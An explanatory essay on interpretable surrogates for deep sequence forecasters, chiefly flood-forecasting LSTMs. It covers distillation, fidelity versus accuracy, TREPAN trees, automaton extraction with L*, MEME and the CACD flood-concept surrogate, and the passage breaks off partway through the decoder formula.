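# Interpretable surrogates for deep sequence forecasters in public-safety decisions

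## Sequence forecasters, surrogates and the decision at stake

Flood agencies forecast how much water a river will carry over the coming days and use the forecast to decide whether to warn the people who live beside it. Some of these forecasts now come from neural networks whose internal calculations nobody can usefully interpret. The same problem arises wherever public bodies act on the output of deep networks, including forecasts of crime, armed conflict or whether a hospital patient will get worse. One proposed remedy is an interpretable surrogate, a much simpler model built from rules, states or named conditions that reproduces the network's forecasts closely enough for people to study it instead. Floods are a good place to start because the physics is familiar enough to check an explanation against.

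Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, report that the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested Google's river model and found its forecasts comparable in quality to those of traditional, locally calibrated models. They report that the institute also wrote the software that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a platform that forecasting services already run. This is Google's own account, published when it released the code in June 2026. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one step at a time and carries a learned memory from each step to the next.

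Suppose such a network predicts that Friday's flow will be high enough for the river to overflow its banks. The duty forecaster can look at all the inputs, from rainfall to the slope of the basin, and at how earlier forecasts turned out, but cannot see how the network produced this one. The high figure may rest on tomorrow's predicted rain, on snow that has been building up since January, or on some accident of the training data. A forecaster who knew that it rested on the rain, and who had just seen the predicted rain shift fifty kilometres south, might well hold the warning back. The reason for a forecast also matters to the public. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, note that authorities routinely attach a cause to a flood forecast, such as "prolonged precipitation over saturated soils", to make it more credible.

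How much people can act on the reasons behind a forecast depends on how the forecast leads to a decision. *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Dublin's city council is piloting an AI warning system that gave 13 to 21 hours' notice in trials, and that experienced staff review every alert before anyone acts on it. Nigeria's framework for the Benue River is more automatic. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025) explains that it releases aid money before a flood once forecasts pass set thresholds, using data from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and Google's Flood Hub. It released 7 million US dollars in September 2025.

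An LSTM probably had little to do with that release. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes it to a GloFAS forecast. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues explain in *AIFL* (2026) that GloFAS has traditionally relied on process-based models, which simulate the movement of water explicitly. Anticipation Hub (2025) also reported at the time that the government's hydrological and meteorological agencies had confirmed the forecasts. But the framework does allow Flood Hub data, and under a threshold rule the reasons behind a forecast can affect the decision only if someone examines them before the money is released.

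### What the network stores

A recurrent network applies one update rule over and over:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new observation, such as one day's weather for a river. The hidden state hₜ is a list of numbers that holds what the network has kept from the series so far, and f is a fixed formula whose coefficients come from training. The network computes the first hidden state from the first day's weather, and each later one from that day's weather and the previous hidden state. After the last day, a final layer converts the hidden state into a forecast. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (Lim and Zohren, 2020) describes the hidden state as a compact summary of past information.

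Older recurrent networks had trouble learning from events far back in the series. The LSTM addresses this with a second list, the cell state cₜ, and with three sets of multipliers between 0 and 1, known as gates:

cₜ = forgetₜ × cₜ₋₁ + inputₜ × candidateₜ

hₜ = outputₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate sets how much of yesterday's cell state the network keeps. The input gate sets how much new material (the "candidate") it adds, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recalculates all the gates every day from that day's weather and the previous hidden state. If the forget gate stays close to 1, the cell state can retain a trace of December's snowfall until spring.

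Like an LSTM, conventional hydrological models update a stored state from its previous value and the day's weather, as Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues point out in *NeuralHydrology* (2019). Hydrologists choose what the state in a conventional model contains, such as the amount of water in the snow, the upper soil and the ground below. In an LSTM, training determines the contents and rewards only the accuracy of the final flow prediction. This is a concern for hydrologists, whose prevailing opinion, according to the same source, is that models "must work well for the right reasons".

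The LSTM that Levinkopf and colleagues set out to explain takes in 365 days of 14 weather and land-surface variables (5,110 values), together with 51 fixed properties of the basin. It ends with a hidden state of 256 numbers, about a twentieth as many as the daily inputs. The hidden state is hard to read partly because of its length, but also because none of the numbers has a unit or a label. Each can depend, through the update rule, on all the others from the day before, so by April a January snowfall may have affected every number. Nothing in training keeps each quantity in a single number, so information about snow could be spread thinly across sixty of them, each of which also carries information about other things. A forecaster looking at the hidden state would have no obvious way to find the information about snow.

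Other river forecasters vary in size and input length. The model in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) also uses 256 numbers, but only 30 days of inputs. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Taccari and colleagues chose 180 days after finding that a full year added negligible accuracy. Google's current model has two LSTM layers of 512 numbers each and takes in a full year of inputs (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, 2026).

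An LSTM can be hard to interpret and still have structure. Kratzert and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with ten hidden units, on a river basin where 56 per cent of precipitation falls in freezing weather, and measured how many past days affected each forecast. In summer, fewer than about 20 days did. Over the winter the number rose to a plateau of 140 to 150 days, which reaches back roughly to the first snow. The network had learned something like snow storage from weather and flow records alone. This is encouraging for describing LSTMs in hydrological terms, though a network with ten units trained on one river is very different from one with 256 units trained on thousands.

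Hydrologists adopted these networks anyway because they forecast well. Traditional models lose much of their skill when a single calibration covers many basins. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained a single LSTM on 531 basins, and it significantly outperformed several hydrological benchmark models.

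### Training a surrogate on the network's forecasts

Distillation means training a surrogate on the outputs of the opaque network, called the teacher, instead of on observed outcomes. (The surrogate also goes by the name of student.) Write sᵢ for the surrogate's output in case i, tᵢ for the teacher's output and oᵢ for the observed value. Ordinary training would look for the model that makes the average of (sᵢ − oᵢ)² as small as possible. Distillation minimises

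(1/N) Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

and the observations drop out of the formula altogether. Suppose the gauge recorded 100 cubic metres per second on a day for which the teacher had forecast 130. A surrogate that returns 130 incurs no penalty, while one that returns the true figure of 100 incurs a penalty of 900. Levinkopf and colleagues train their flood surrogate on this objective.

A surrogate is penalised for giving a correct answer where the model is wrong, because it can help find the model's faults only if it copies them. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) studied a model that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. The model's inputs wrongly included the time until recurrence, which gives the answer away. They distilled the model into small decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions, on ten random splits of the data. The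 invalid input appeared in all ten trees, and in six of them it was the first question.

Distillation also eases the shortage of records of past events, because one can run the teacher on any number of artificial inputs. Bastani and colleagues generate such inputs to keep their trees from overfitting a small data set.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match what happened. In river forecasting a single formula can serve for both, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). For predictions pₜ, observations oₜ and the mean observation ō,

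NSE = 1 − Σ(pₜ − oₜ)² / Σ(oₜ − ō)²

If the observed flows are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, totalling 2. The mean of the observations is 4, and their squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, totalling 8. The NSE is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as always predicting the mean scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

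For Google's current model, Cohen and colleagues report a median NSE of 0.83 on the day of issue and 0.64 seven days ahead, on rivers whose gauge records were used in training. On rivers without such records, the seven-day figure is 0.48. Taccari and colleagues report a median of 0.53 for the European model, but on different rivers and in different years, so we can't use these figures to rank the two models.

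A fidelity score uses the same formula, with the teacher's forecasts in place of the observations. If a teacher made the predictions 3, 4 and 5 and a surrogate returned the same values, the surrogate would have a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.75. The two scores are easy to confuse when both are reported as an NSE. Levinkopf and colleagues give a median fidelity of 0.70 for their surrogate, measured against its LSTM teacher, and a median accuracy of about 0.60 for the LSTM, measured against the rivers. These figures don't show that the surrogate forecasts better than the LSTM, because neither measures how well the surrogate matches the rivers.

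Bastani and colleagues report all three comparisons for their trees. One of their teachers was a neural network that classified wines by origin. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with false alarms and misses. The network scored 0.795 against the true origins. The tree distilled from it scored 0.755 against the true origins and 0.913 against the network. For interpretation, they treat the tree's score against the network as the one that matters, even when the teacher performs poorly.

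### One forecast or the whole model

A local surrogate approximates the teacher around a single forecast. A global surrogate is one model that approximates the teacher over the whole range of inputs, which for a flood network means every river and season.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a single forecast by fitting a small linear model around it. To explain Friday's high figure, the user makes many slightly altered copies of its inputs (a little less rain on Tuesday, a warmer Wednesday), runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A large coefficient for Tuesday's rain, for example, means that small changes in that rain change the forecast a lot. But next week's forecast needs a new linear model, and Levinkopf and colleagues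 object that thousands of separate local models do not form a coherent account of the network as a whole.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, divides one forecast into contributions that add up to the gap between that forecast and a baseline, such as the average forecast. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory, which adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the forecast, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose the baseline is 50, heavy rain alone raises the forecast to 90, wet soil alone raises it to 60, and the two together raise it to 120. Rain adds 40 if it comes first and 60 if it comes after soil, so its contribution is 50. Soil adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after rain, so its contribution is 20. The baseline and the two contributions add up to the forecast of 120. Levinkopf and colleagues build their surrogate from SHAP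 values, but they consider the raw values too local to tell one flood mechanism, such as snowmelt, from another across a whole data set.

Lim and Zohren class both methods as surrogates and warn that such explanations typically ignore how later inputs depend on earlier ones. This is a serious defect for floods, because removing Tuesday's rain while leaving Wednesday's soil just as wet creates conditions that could hardly have occurred. The network's response to them may reveal little about real storms.

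A global surrogate gives an agency one description that it can check against hydrological knowledge before any flood arrives. Examples include the trees of Bastani and colleagues and the flood model of Levinkopf and colleagues, which expresses each forecast through six concepts (named conditions such as "delayed snowmelt"). But one simple model then has to fit everywhere, which is difficult.

Whether a surrogate explains its teacher or replaces it is a separate choice. Bastani and colleagues intend the surrogate to explain. People study and debug the tree while the original model stays in service, so performance does not suffer. The flood surrogate could not replace the LSTM, because it needs the LSTM's final hidden state as input. A surrogate that replaces its teacher issues the forecasts itself, so its accuracy matters more to the public than its fidelity to the teacher. A surrogate that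 only explains can give reasons for a forecast that nobody issued. If the network forecasts 300 cubic metres per second and the surrogate returns 180, the surrogate's reasons explain a flow of 180, while the agency bases its warning on 300.

One answer to the duty forecaster's problem is to keep the network and explain it with a surrogate that closely approximates it. Another is to forecast with an inherently interpretable model, whose calculation people can read, so that the reasons given are always the ones that produced the forecast. A third is that a record of accurate forecasts for floods outside the network's training data is enough to justify a warning, even without an explanation.

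## The case for surrogates: decision trees and state machines extracted from recurrent networks

Extracting a surrogate lets an agency understand a flood network that already works well without rebuilding it. Bastani and colleagues argue that if the surrogate is close enough to the original, any fault in the original should also appear in the surrogate. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) make much the same argument in *MEME*. They add that a surrogate can describe a network that has already been trained, while many other ways of explaining recurrent networks rely on attention mechanisms, extra components that weight parts of the input, which require developers to change the network's design or training.

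This approach depends on a surrogate that closely matches the original model and that a person can read. Researchers have been trying to build such surrogates since the 1990s, first with decision trees and then with small state machines.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

Ordinary methods for building a decision tree run short of data as the tree grows. Each question splits the cases between two branches, so with records from 303 heart patients, only a few dozen may be left for selecting the fourth question on a branch. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, addressed this with TREPAN, an algorithm that generates extra cases and uses the trained network to classify them.

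TREPAN first replaces the recorded outcome of every training case with the network's own classification. It then adds questions one at a time, starting wherever the tree has most to gain. For each branch n it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40 per cent of cases arrive at one branch and the tree matches the network on 90 per cent of them. Another branch receives only 10 per cent of cases, but the tree matches the network on just half. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN works on the smaller branch first.

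To choose a question for that branch, TREPAN generates cases that could have reached it. If the path runs through "over 60" and "high blood pressure", every generated patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure. TREPAN draws the other values at random from each variable's distribution in the training data, and the network classifies each generated patient. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined, for choosing each question.

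A question in a TREPAN tree can test whether at least m of n conditions are true. For a river, it might require at least two of saturated soil, melting snow and more than 40 millimetres of rain. TREPAN finds the best single condition, then tries adding others, with or without raising the number required. A branch ends in an answer once TREPAN estimates with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the cases reaching that point belong to one class. Otherwise the tree keeps growing until it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

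They tried TREPAN on four problems. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of held-back test cases, with the lowest agreement for promoters (a type of DNA sequence) and the highest for congressional voting records. The heart-disease network was right about 84.5 per cent of patients and its TREPAN tree about 81.8 per cent. Two ordinary tree-growing methods, trained on the patients' actual diagnoses, were right about 71.0 and 74.6 per cent. This is a good result for surrogates, since the tree that copied the network was more accurate than similar trees trained on the diagnoses themselves.

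This result deserves somewhat less weight for two reasons. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven explains that he selected problems on which networks beat ordinary trees, because there is little reason to extract a tree from a network otherwise. The result therefore can't show how often a network improves on an ordinary tree. The four networks also had no memory, and each took a single record, such as one patient's test results, and gave one answer.

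### A tree for an exchange-rate forecaster

*Understanding Time-Series Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) brought TREPAN closer to sequence forecasting by applying it to a network that predicted movements in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Craven's thesis also describes the experiment. Other researchers had built the network without planning to extract rules from it, which makes it a fairer test than a network trained for that purpose. The network was not recurrent. Its builders had summarized the past in 69 daily indicators, including measures of recent price movement, interest rates and stock indices, and by the end of training the network used 20 of them.

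TREPAN cannot reproduce numerical forecasts, so Craven had it copy only the direction, up or down. It could likewise copy a flood network's forecast of whether a river will overflow, but not its forecast of the amount of water. Over 216 test days, the network got the direction right 61.6 per cent of the time and the tree 60.6 per cent, a difference of two days. A naive rule that the rate would move in the same direction as the day before was right 52.8 per cent of the time. The article's abstract says the tree is as accurate as the network, and the difference in these results is too small to distinguish them. But with so few test days, even the network's lead over the naive rule was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

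The tree agreed with the network on about 80 per cent of days. It reached that level with its first question, and adding more questions hardly helped, which Craven calls disappointing. The two models were about equally accurate, but they gave opposite forecasts on roughly one day in five.

Craven's explanation is that most of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down". The tree matched the network much better on large movements, and simulated trading on the tree's forecasts produced a profit curve very similar to the network's. He found the same pattern in a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four questions chose the same action as the network about 90 per cent of the time, and nearly all the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally.

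That is reassuring for lifts, where a wrong choice between two near-equal options does little harm, but less so for floods. A duty forecaster would particularly want an explanation when a forecast is very close to the level at which a river overflows. If disagreements cluster around that threshold too, the surrogate will be least reliable when someone is deciding whether to issue a warning.

The exchange-rate tree was also less simple than it looked. It had five questions, against 103 in a tree that a standard method grew from the same data, but the first was whether any five of ten conditions held. *Data Mining in Finance* points out that this test is equivalent to 252 ordinary rules, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten, and questions whether it is easier to understand. Craven and Shavlik had measured readability by counting the questions and symbols in a tree, because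 comprehensibility is hard to measure. Such a count can understate how hard a question is to understand.

### Sampling realistic inputs

Invented cases help only if they resemble real ones. Craven tested this by running TREPAN without them. The trees became clearly worse copies of the network on three of his six classification problems, but considerably better ones on another, diagnosing faults in telephone lines. The variables in that problem depended heavily on one another, and TREPAN had been drawing them more or less separately, which produced misleading combinations. Weather variables also depend on one another, so drawing rainfall and soil moisture separately will produce many weeks with torrential rain and dry ground.

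Bastani and colleagues describe the data somewhat better by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the training inputs. The variables are still independent within each component, but the components can differ. One might represent a wet season with heavy rain and soaked soil, and another a dry season with neither. To choose a question for a branch, the algorithm picks a component, favoring those that fit the conditions on the path to that branch, and draws values that satisfy those conditions. The original model then labels each invented case, and the algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels.

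They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. This guarantee covers only the error from having too few samples. A small tree can still be too simple to match the original model, and if the mixture describes real weather poorly, drawing more samples from it will not fix that.

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues grew ordinary trees from the original data alone, using the model's labels. Sampling gave closer copies on every problem, though often only slightly. For the wine network, it raised the tree's score against the network by less than 0.01. But a small difference in agreement can accompany a large difference in performance. With a controller that keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, the tree grown with sampling chose the same action as the controller 86.8 per cent of the time and the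 ordinary tree 83.8 per cent. When the trees themselves had to balance the pole, the first scored 190 and the second 35.6, compared with the controller's 200. Each action changes what comes next, so a few wrong moves in bad places can bring the pole down.

Bastani and colleagues extracted ten decision trees from a model that predicted students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, always below earlier grades and past failures. In five of those seven, it mattered for students who were already doing badly. The researchers then measured how much the original model's predictions differed by gender within the groups identified by the trees, and found a difference of between 0.44 and 0.77 points on a 20-point scale. A simple ranking of important inputs would not have shown which students were affected.

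That second step seems to me the best part of the case for surrogates. It does not require a perfect copy, because the tree was used only to decide where to look, and the evidence came from the original model. An agency could use a flood surrogate the same way. If the surrogate appeared not to use snow data in mountain basins, hydrologists could vary the snow inputs and see whether the network's own forecasts changed. But they would not know to check for a fault in the network that the surrogate did not reproduce.

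### Copying a network that has a memory

A decision tree takes all its inputs at once, which suits a patient's test results better than a year of weather. A tree of 15 simple questions could use at most 15 of the flood LSTM's 5,110 daily inputs, and a hydrologist would learn little from a question such as whether more than ten millimetres of rain fell 212 days ago. A surrogate that processes the days in order, as the network does, makes more sense.

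The simplest candidate is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each new symbol. Suppose a network sees only whether each day was wet or dry and issues a warning whenever the last two days were wet. An automaton small enough to draw by hand can copy it with three states, for a dry day, one wet day, and two or more wet days in a row.

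The hard part is finding the states. One older method divides the range of every number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With only two intervals per number, a hidden state of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ regions, about a thousand trillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on their own networks and could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds.

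Their alternative uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to work out the states from the network's outputs. L* runs sequences through the network and puts two histories in the same state only if the outputs have matched after every continuation tried so far. In the example, the network gives no warning after a single wet day or a single dry day. If a wet day follows, it gives a warning in the first case but not in the second, so the two histories need separate states.

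Once its table of answers is consistent, L* builds a candidate automaton. The next step is to confirm that the automaton matches the network or find a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ. Nobody can check every possible sequence, so Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples using a second, rougher model of the network, which initially treats all hidden states as one region. The search explores the automaton and the rough model together, and when they conflict, it runs the relevant sequences through the network. If the network's output differs from the automaton's, L* uses the counterexample to revise the automaton. If the rough model is wrong, the algorithm splits one of that model's regions and restarts the comparison.

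Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. Running out of counterexamples is much weaker evidence that the two match, because the automaton and the rough model can make the same mistakes.

The method works very well when a small automaton can reproduce the network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages defined by ten-state automata, and the extracted automata matched the networks on an average of at least 99.8 per cent of test sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols. They also trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, compared with 87 and 94 per cent when the researchers used random sampling to find counterexamples.

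### The email-address network

An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Yet the search took only 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It found two more counterexamples, "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", in less than four seconds each. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

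The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, which helps explain how a network with a perfect score could still make such basic errors. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people should interpret test-set results "with extreme caution". A public agency might similarly worry that a flood network with an excellent record in ordinary winters has an undiscovered fault that would appear in an unusual one. The experiment shows that a targeted search can find errors that a large test set misses, though it doesn't show that flood networks have such faults.

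The extraction failed to explain the network, however. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and the next revision ran out of time. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The errors were still genuine, because each came from running the network itself. The email network is thus an example of how a surrogate method can help audit a model without making it understandable.

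L* is also hard to apply to rivers or patients because it needs a finite alphabet, and rainfall and blood pressure are continuous. The data can be converted into symbols first. *Noisy Time Series Prediction* (2001) did this for exchange rates, which made it easier to extract rules from its recurrent network. But rounding every day's weather to "wet" or "dry" discards most of what a flood forecast depends on. Craven observed in 1996 that automaton extraction had not yet found a successful real-world application, and according to Kazhdan and colleagues, work up to 2020 still concentrated on language tasks with one stream of symbols.

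### MEME: states for continuous data

Kazhdan and colleagues designed MEME for sequences of several continuous measurements. They tested it on two LSTMs. One used temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide readings to detect whether an office was occupied. The other used 17 clinical variables from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and consciousness scores, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

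The method first runs the training sequences through the network and records the hidden state at each step. In the hospital network, the hidden state is a list of 100 numbers from the last of three LSTM layers. The k-means algorithm then groups similar hidden states into a chosen number of clusters. Kazhdan and colleagues used two clusters for the office and three for the hospital.

Next, the researchers give each cluster a name, which they call a concept. If more than 80 per cent of a cluster's hidden states belong to one class, the cluster takes the name of that class. Otherwise, it is named "uncertain". For example, if 870 of a cluster's 1,000 hidden states belong to the class for death, which the researchers call "sick", the cluster is also named "sick".

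MEME then copies how the network moves between clusters. From the training sequences, it collects every case in which the network was in the "uncertain" cluster, along with the next set of measurements and the cluster that followed. It uses these cases to train a classifier that predicts the next cluster from the measurements, and it trains separate classifiers for "sick" and "healthy". Each classifier's task is simpler than the LSTM's full update rule because it covers only one starting cluster. Kazhdan and colleagues tried both decision trees at most three questions deep and small neural networks with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units.

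Finally, MEME assigns each cluster the most common output among its hidden states. It does this for "uncertain" clusters too, so the surrogate always produces an output.

Kazhdan and colleagues trace one patient through three sets of readings. The surrogate starts in "uncertain", the cluster that contains the network's initial hidden state. The classifier for "uncertain" takes the first readings and predicts "uncertain", so the state does not change. The same classifier takes the second readings and predicts "sick". The classifier for "sick" then takes the third readings and predicts "sick" again. If the record stopped there, the surrogate would predict that the patient will die.

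The trace shows that the change occurred at the second set of readings, which a doctor couldn't learn from the hidden state. It doesn't directly show why the change occurred. This version of the surrogate used small neural networks as its classifiers, so Kazhdan and colleagues had to apply LIME to each step to estimate which measurements had mattered. With decision trees, a doctor could read the conditions directly, and there would be no more than three.

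The trees also give an overall view of the model. In the office network, light was the most important variable for deciding whether an occupied room had become empty, which makes sense because people tend to switch the lights on when they come in. In the hospital data, the network always passed through "uncertain" on the way from "healthy" to "sick". The surrogate turns this pattern into a rule. Its tree for "healthy" has no branch that leads to "sick", so however suddenly a patient collapses, the surrogate needs at least one more set of readings to get there.

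| | Office occupancy | Hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy of the surrogate with trees | 95.8% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy of the surrogate with small networks | 96.0% | 82.3% |
| Fidelity of the surrogate with trees | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Fidelity of the surrogate with small networks | 97.1% | 91.7% |

The office results are close to ideal, but the task is easy because the current readings are almost enough to determine the answer. Giving the classifiers earlier readings as well made the copy slightly worse. The hospital data are a better test of whether MEME can copy a network that depends on its memory. The tree surrogate's predictions differed from the network's for one patient in eight, and the small-network surrogate's differed for one in twelve. The tree surrogate's errors in copying the network were mainly on patients the network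 predicted would die.

### How far the hospital result supports the case

Even these figures come from favourable conditions. The hospital network gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and Kazhdan and colleagues built and tested the surrogates only on patients who scored at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. They did this to capture the network's typical behaviour, and left the other patients for future work. But a doctor might well want an explanation for a patient who scores 0.55, and the published fidelity does not cover such patients. They also do not specify whether the network's 85.5 per cent accuracy refers to the same group, which makes the loss of accuracy harder to judge than the fidelity.

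The hospital network learned to make one prediction, at the end of the 48 hours. MEME needs a label at every step, so it also has to obtain predictions from the network at earlier points. Those earlier predictions were never checked during training. In the trace of a patient's path, the final "sick" is therefore better supported than the first, even though the trace is useful because it shows when "sick" first appears.

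MEME also discards much of the network's memory. It reduces 100 numbers to one of three named clusters, then treats every patient in the "uncertain" cluster alike. If one patient has been declining for a day and another recovering, the same new readings will still send both to the same next state. Kazhdan and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the classifiers several earlier sets of readings, which improved the small-network version by about 2 per cent and made little difference to the trees. The loss of memory could matter more for rivers, where snow that fell months ago may determine how a basin responds to rain today.

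Weiss and colleagues had found k-means clusters inadequate for their networks. With up to 100 clusters, they could not recover the rules for balanced parentheses beyond shallow nesting, and for the email network they got an automaton that rejected every string. These results suggest that a handful of clusters may fail badly on a network that must track something precisely. They don't refute MEME, whose classifiers can use the full measurements and whose fidelity in the hospital is reasonably high.

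Choosing a classifier again means trading off closeness against readability. Small networks copy the hospital network more closely than trees do, but they are opaque and need explanations of their own. Kazhdan and colleagues compared which measurements mattered most when a patient's state was "uncertain". The tree's four most important variables were all among the small network's top five. But the small network's second most important variable, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing in, was not in the tree's top five. A doctor who read only the tree could easily underestimate that variable's importance.

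The biggest weakness is in the states' names. "Sick" means that the network's hidden state resembles others that lead to a prediction of death, so explaining that prediction by saying the patient was in the "sick" state comes close to repeating it. A doctor wants to know whether the network has picked up failing lungs, an infection or something else, and none of the three names gives that information.

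Kazhdan and colleagues had hoped that finer clusters would separate such conditions. Their illustration divides "sick" into a common cold, a respiratory condition and a heart condition. In the experiment, adding a fourth cluster only produced a second cluster with a name already in use. The two might well correspond to different illnesses, as the researchers suggest, but MEME names clusters after the possible outcomes, so the names can't distinguish them. A person would have to examine the patients in each cluster and work out what they had in common.

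Designers of concept bottlenecks avoid this by building named conditions into the forecasting model, which requires training a new one. The flood surrogate that Levinkopf and colleagues published in 2026 leaves the original LSTM in place, as MEME does, and takes its names from hydrology instead of from the outcomes. "Delayed snowmelt" is a possible cause of a flood, so a human forecaster can check it against the snow on the ground.

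## The case for surrogates: flood concepts distilled from an LSTM

Levinkopf and colleagues built their six-concept surrogate for high flows with a method they call Context-Aware Concept Distillation (CACD). They want authorities to be able to check a forecast against established hydrological knowledge before issuing a public alert, and to account for the alert afterwards.

Efrat Morin, the hydrologist among the three, supplied the data and the LSTM and works closely with national water authorities. Her interest in the problem predates CACD. In *Interpreting Machine-Learning Flood Prediction Models*, Morin, Rojas and colleagues (2022) noted the criticism that machine-learning models give no understanding of what produces a flood, even when they outperform traditional ones. In *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations*, Wang and Gupta (2024)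 observe that many practitioners hesitate to give up traditional models, even though these models predict less accurately, because a model that people can relate to physical processes is more credible in decisions.

Other researchers had already used interpretable machine learning to sort floods by cause. Levinkopf and colleagues object that this work is often qualitative and doesn't show whether the causes are useful in operations. In CACD, they therefore test the six concepts by rebuilding the LSTM's forecast from them and the basin's fixed properties. They argue that if the rebuilt forecast is close to the original, the concepts must capture how the LSTM reached it, and much of the case for CACD depends on whether this inference is valid.

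### From SHAP values to six concepts

Training a concept bottleneck would require many high flows whose causes an expert had already identified. Caravan, the worldwide river data set that CACD uses, has no such labels. It covers millions of basin-days, and an expert would have to weigh 65 variables to label a single event. CACD instead groups similar forecasts and then names the groups.

The grouping uses SHAP values, one for each of the 5,110 daily inputs and 51 fixed basin properties behind a forecast. Two forecasts are similar if the LSTM responded to the same inputs in the same way. Grouping by weather alone would put heavy rain on paved ground, where it causes a flood, with the same rain on sand, where it hardly raises the river.

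There are too many daily values to cluster directly, so CACD divides the year before the forecast into seven windows: 0–2, 3–7, 8–14, 15–30, 31–60, 61–180 and 181–364 days back. The windows are short near the forecast date, where a difference of one day can separate surface runoff from flow through shallow soil. The longest window is meant to capture deep groundwater.

CACD then calculates four statistics for each variable in each window. In the formulas, φₜ is the variable's SHAP value t days before the forecast, n is the number of days in the window, and all sums run over those days.

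Net influence = Σ φₜ

Magnitude M = Σ |φₜ|

Peak lag = Σ t φₜ² / Σ φₜ²

Concentration = (Σ (|φₜ|/M)² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose rain has SHAP values of 8 on the forecast day, 2 the day before and −2 the day before that. The net influence is 8 and the magnitude is 12. The peak lag is 12/72, or about 0.17 days, which is short because the largest value falls on the forecast day. The three days account for 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the magnitude. The squares of these shares add up to 0.5, which corresponds to a concentration of 0.25 on a scale from 0, when all three days matter equally, to 1, when a single day accounts for everything. Concentration therefore helps to tell a cloudburst from a steady thaw.

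Each list contains 392 numbers, from four statistics for each of fourteen variables over seven windows, plus 51 for the fixed properties. CACD groups these lists with k-means, which MEME applies to hidden states. A preliminary analysis had shown a sharp division between forecasts that depend mainly on water already stored in the basin and those that depend mainly on new rain. Levinkopf and colleagues therefore split the forecasts into those two groups and then split each group into three.

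| Concept | Group | Inputs with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Subsurface flow | Stored water | Recent rain (negative influence), slope, shallow groundwater |
| Delayed snowmelt | Stored water | Water held in snow, temperature |
| Steep saturated runoff | Stored water | Steep slope, rain two to four weeks earlier |
| Rainfall-runoff | New rain | Rain in the past week, slope |
| Wet-soil storm | New rain | Rain, moisture in the upper three soil layers |
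| Convective flash flood | New rain | Rain in the past two days, steep slope |

### From concepts back to a flow

Two more models connect these concepts to the forecasts. The first, the encoder, is a small neural network that takes the LSTM's final hidden state and returns six probabilities, one for each concept, which add up to 1. Levinkopf and colleagues train it to predict which cluster a forecast belongs to, then freeze it. The encoder uses only the hidden state, so a new forecast needs no SHAP calculation.

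The second model, the decoder, converts the probabilities into a flow:

ŷ = W(xₛ) · p + b(xₛ)

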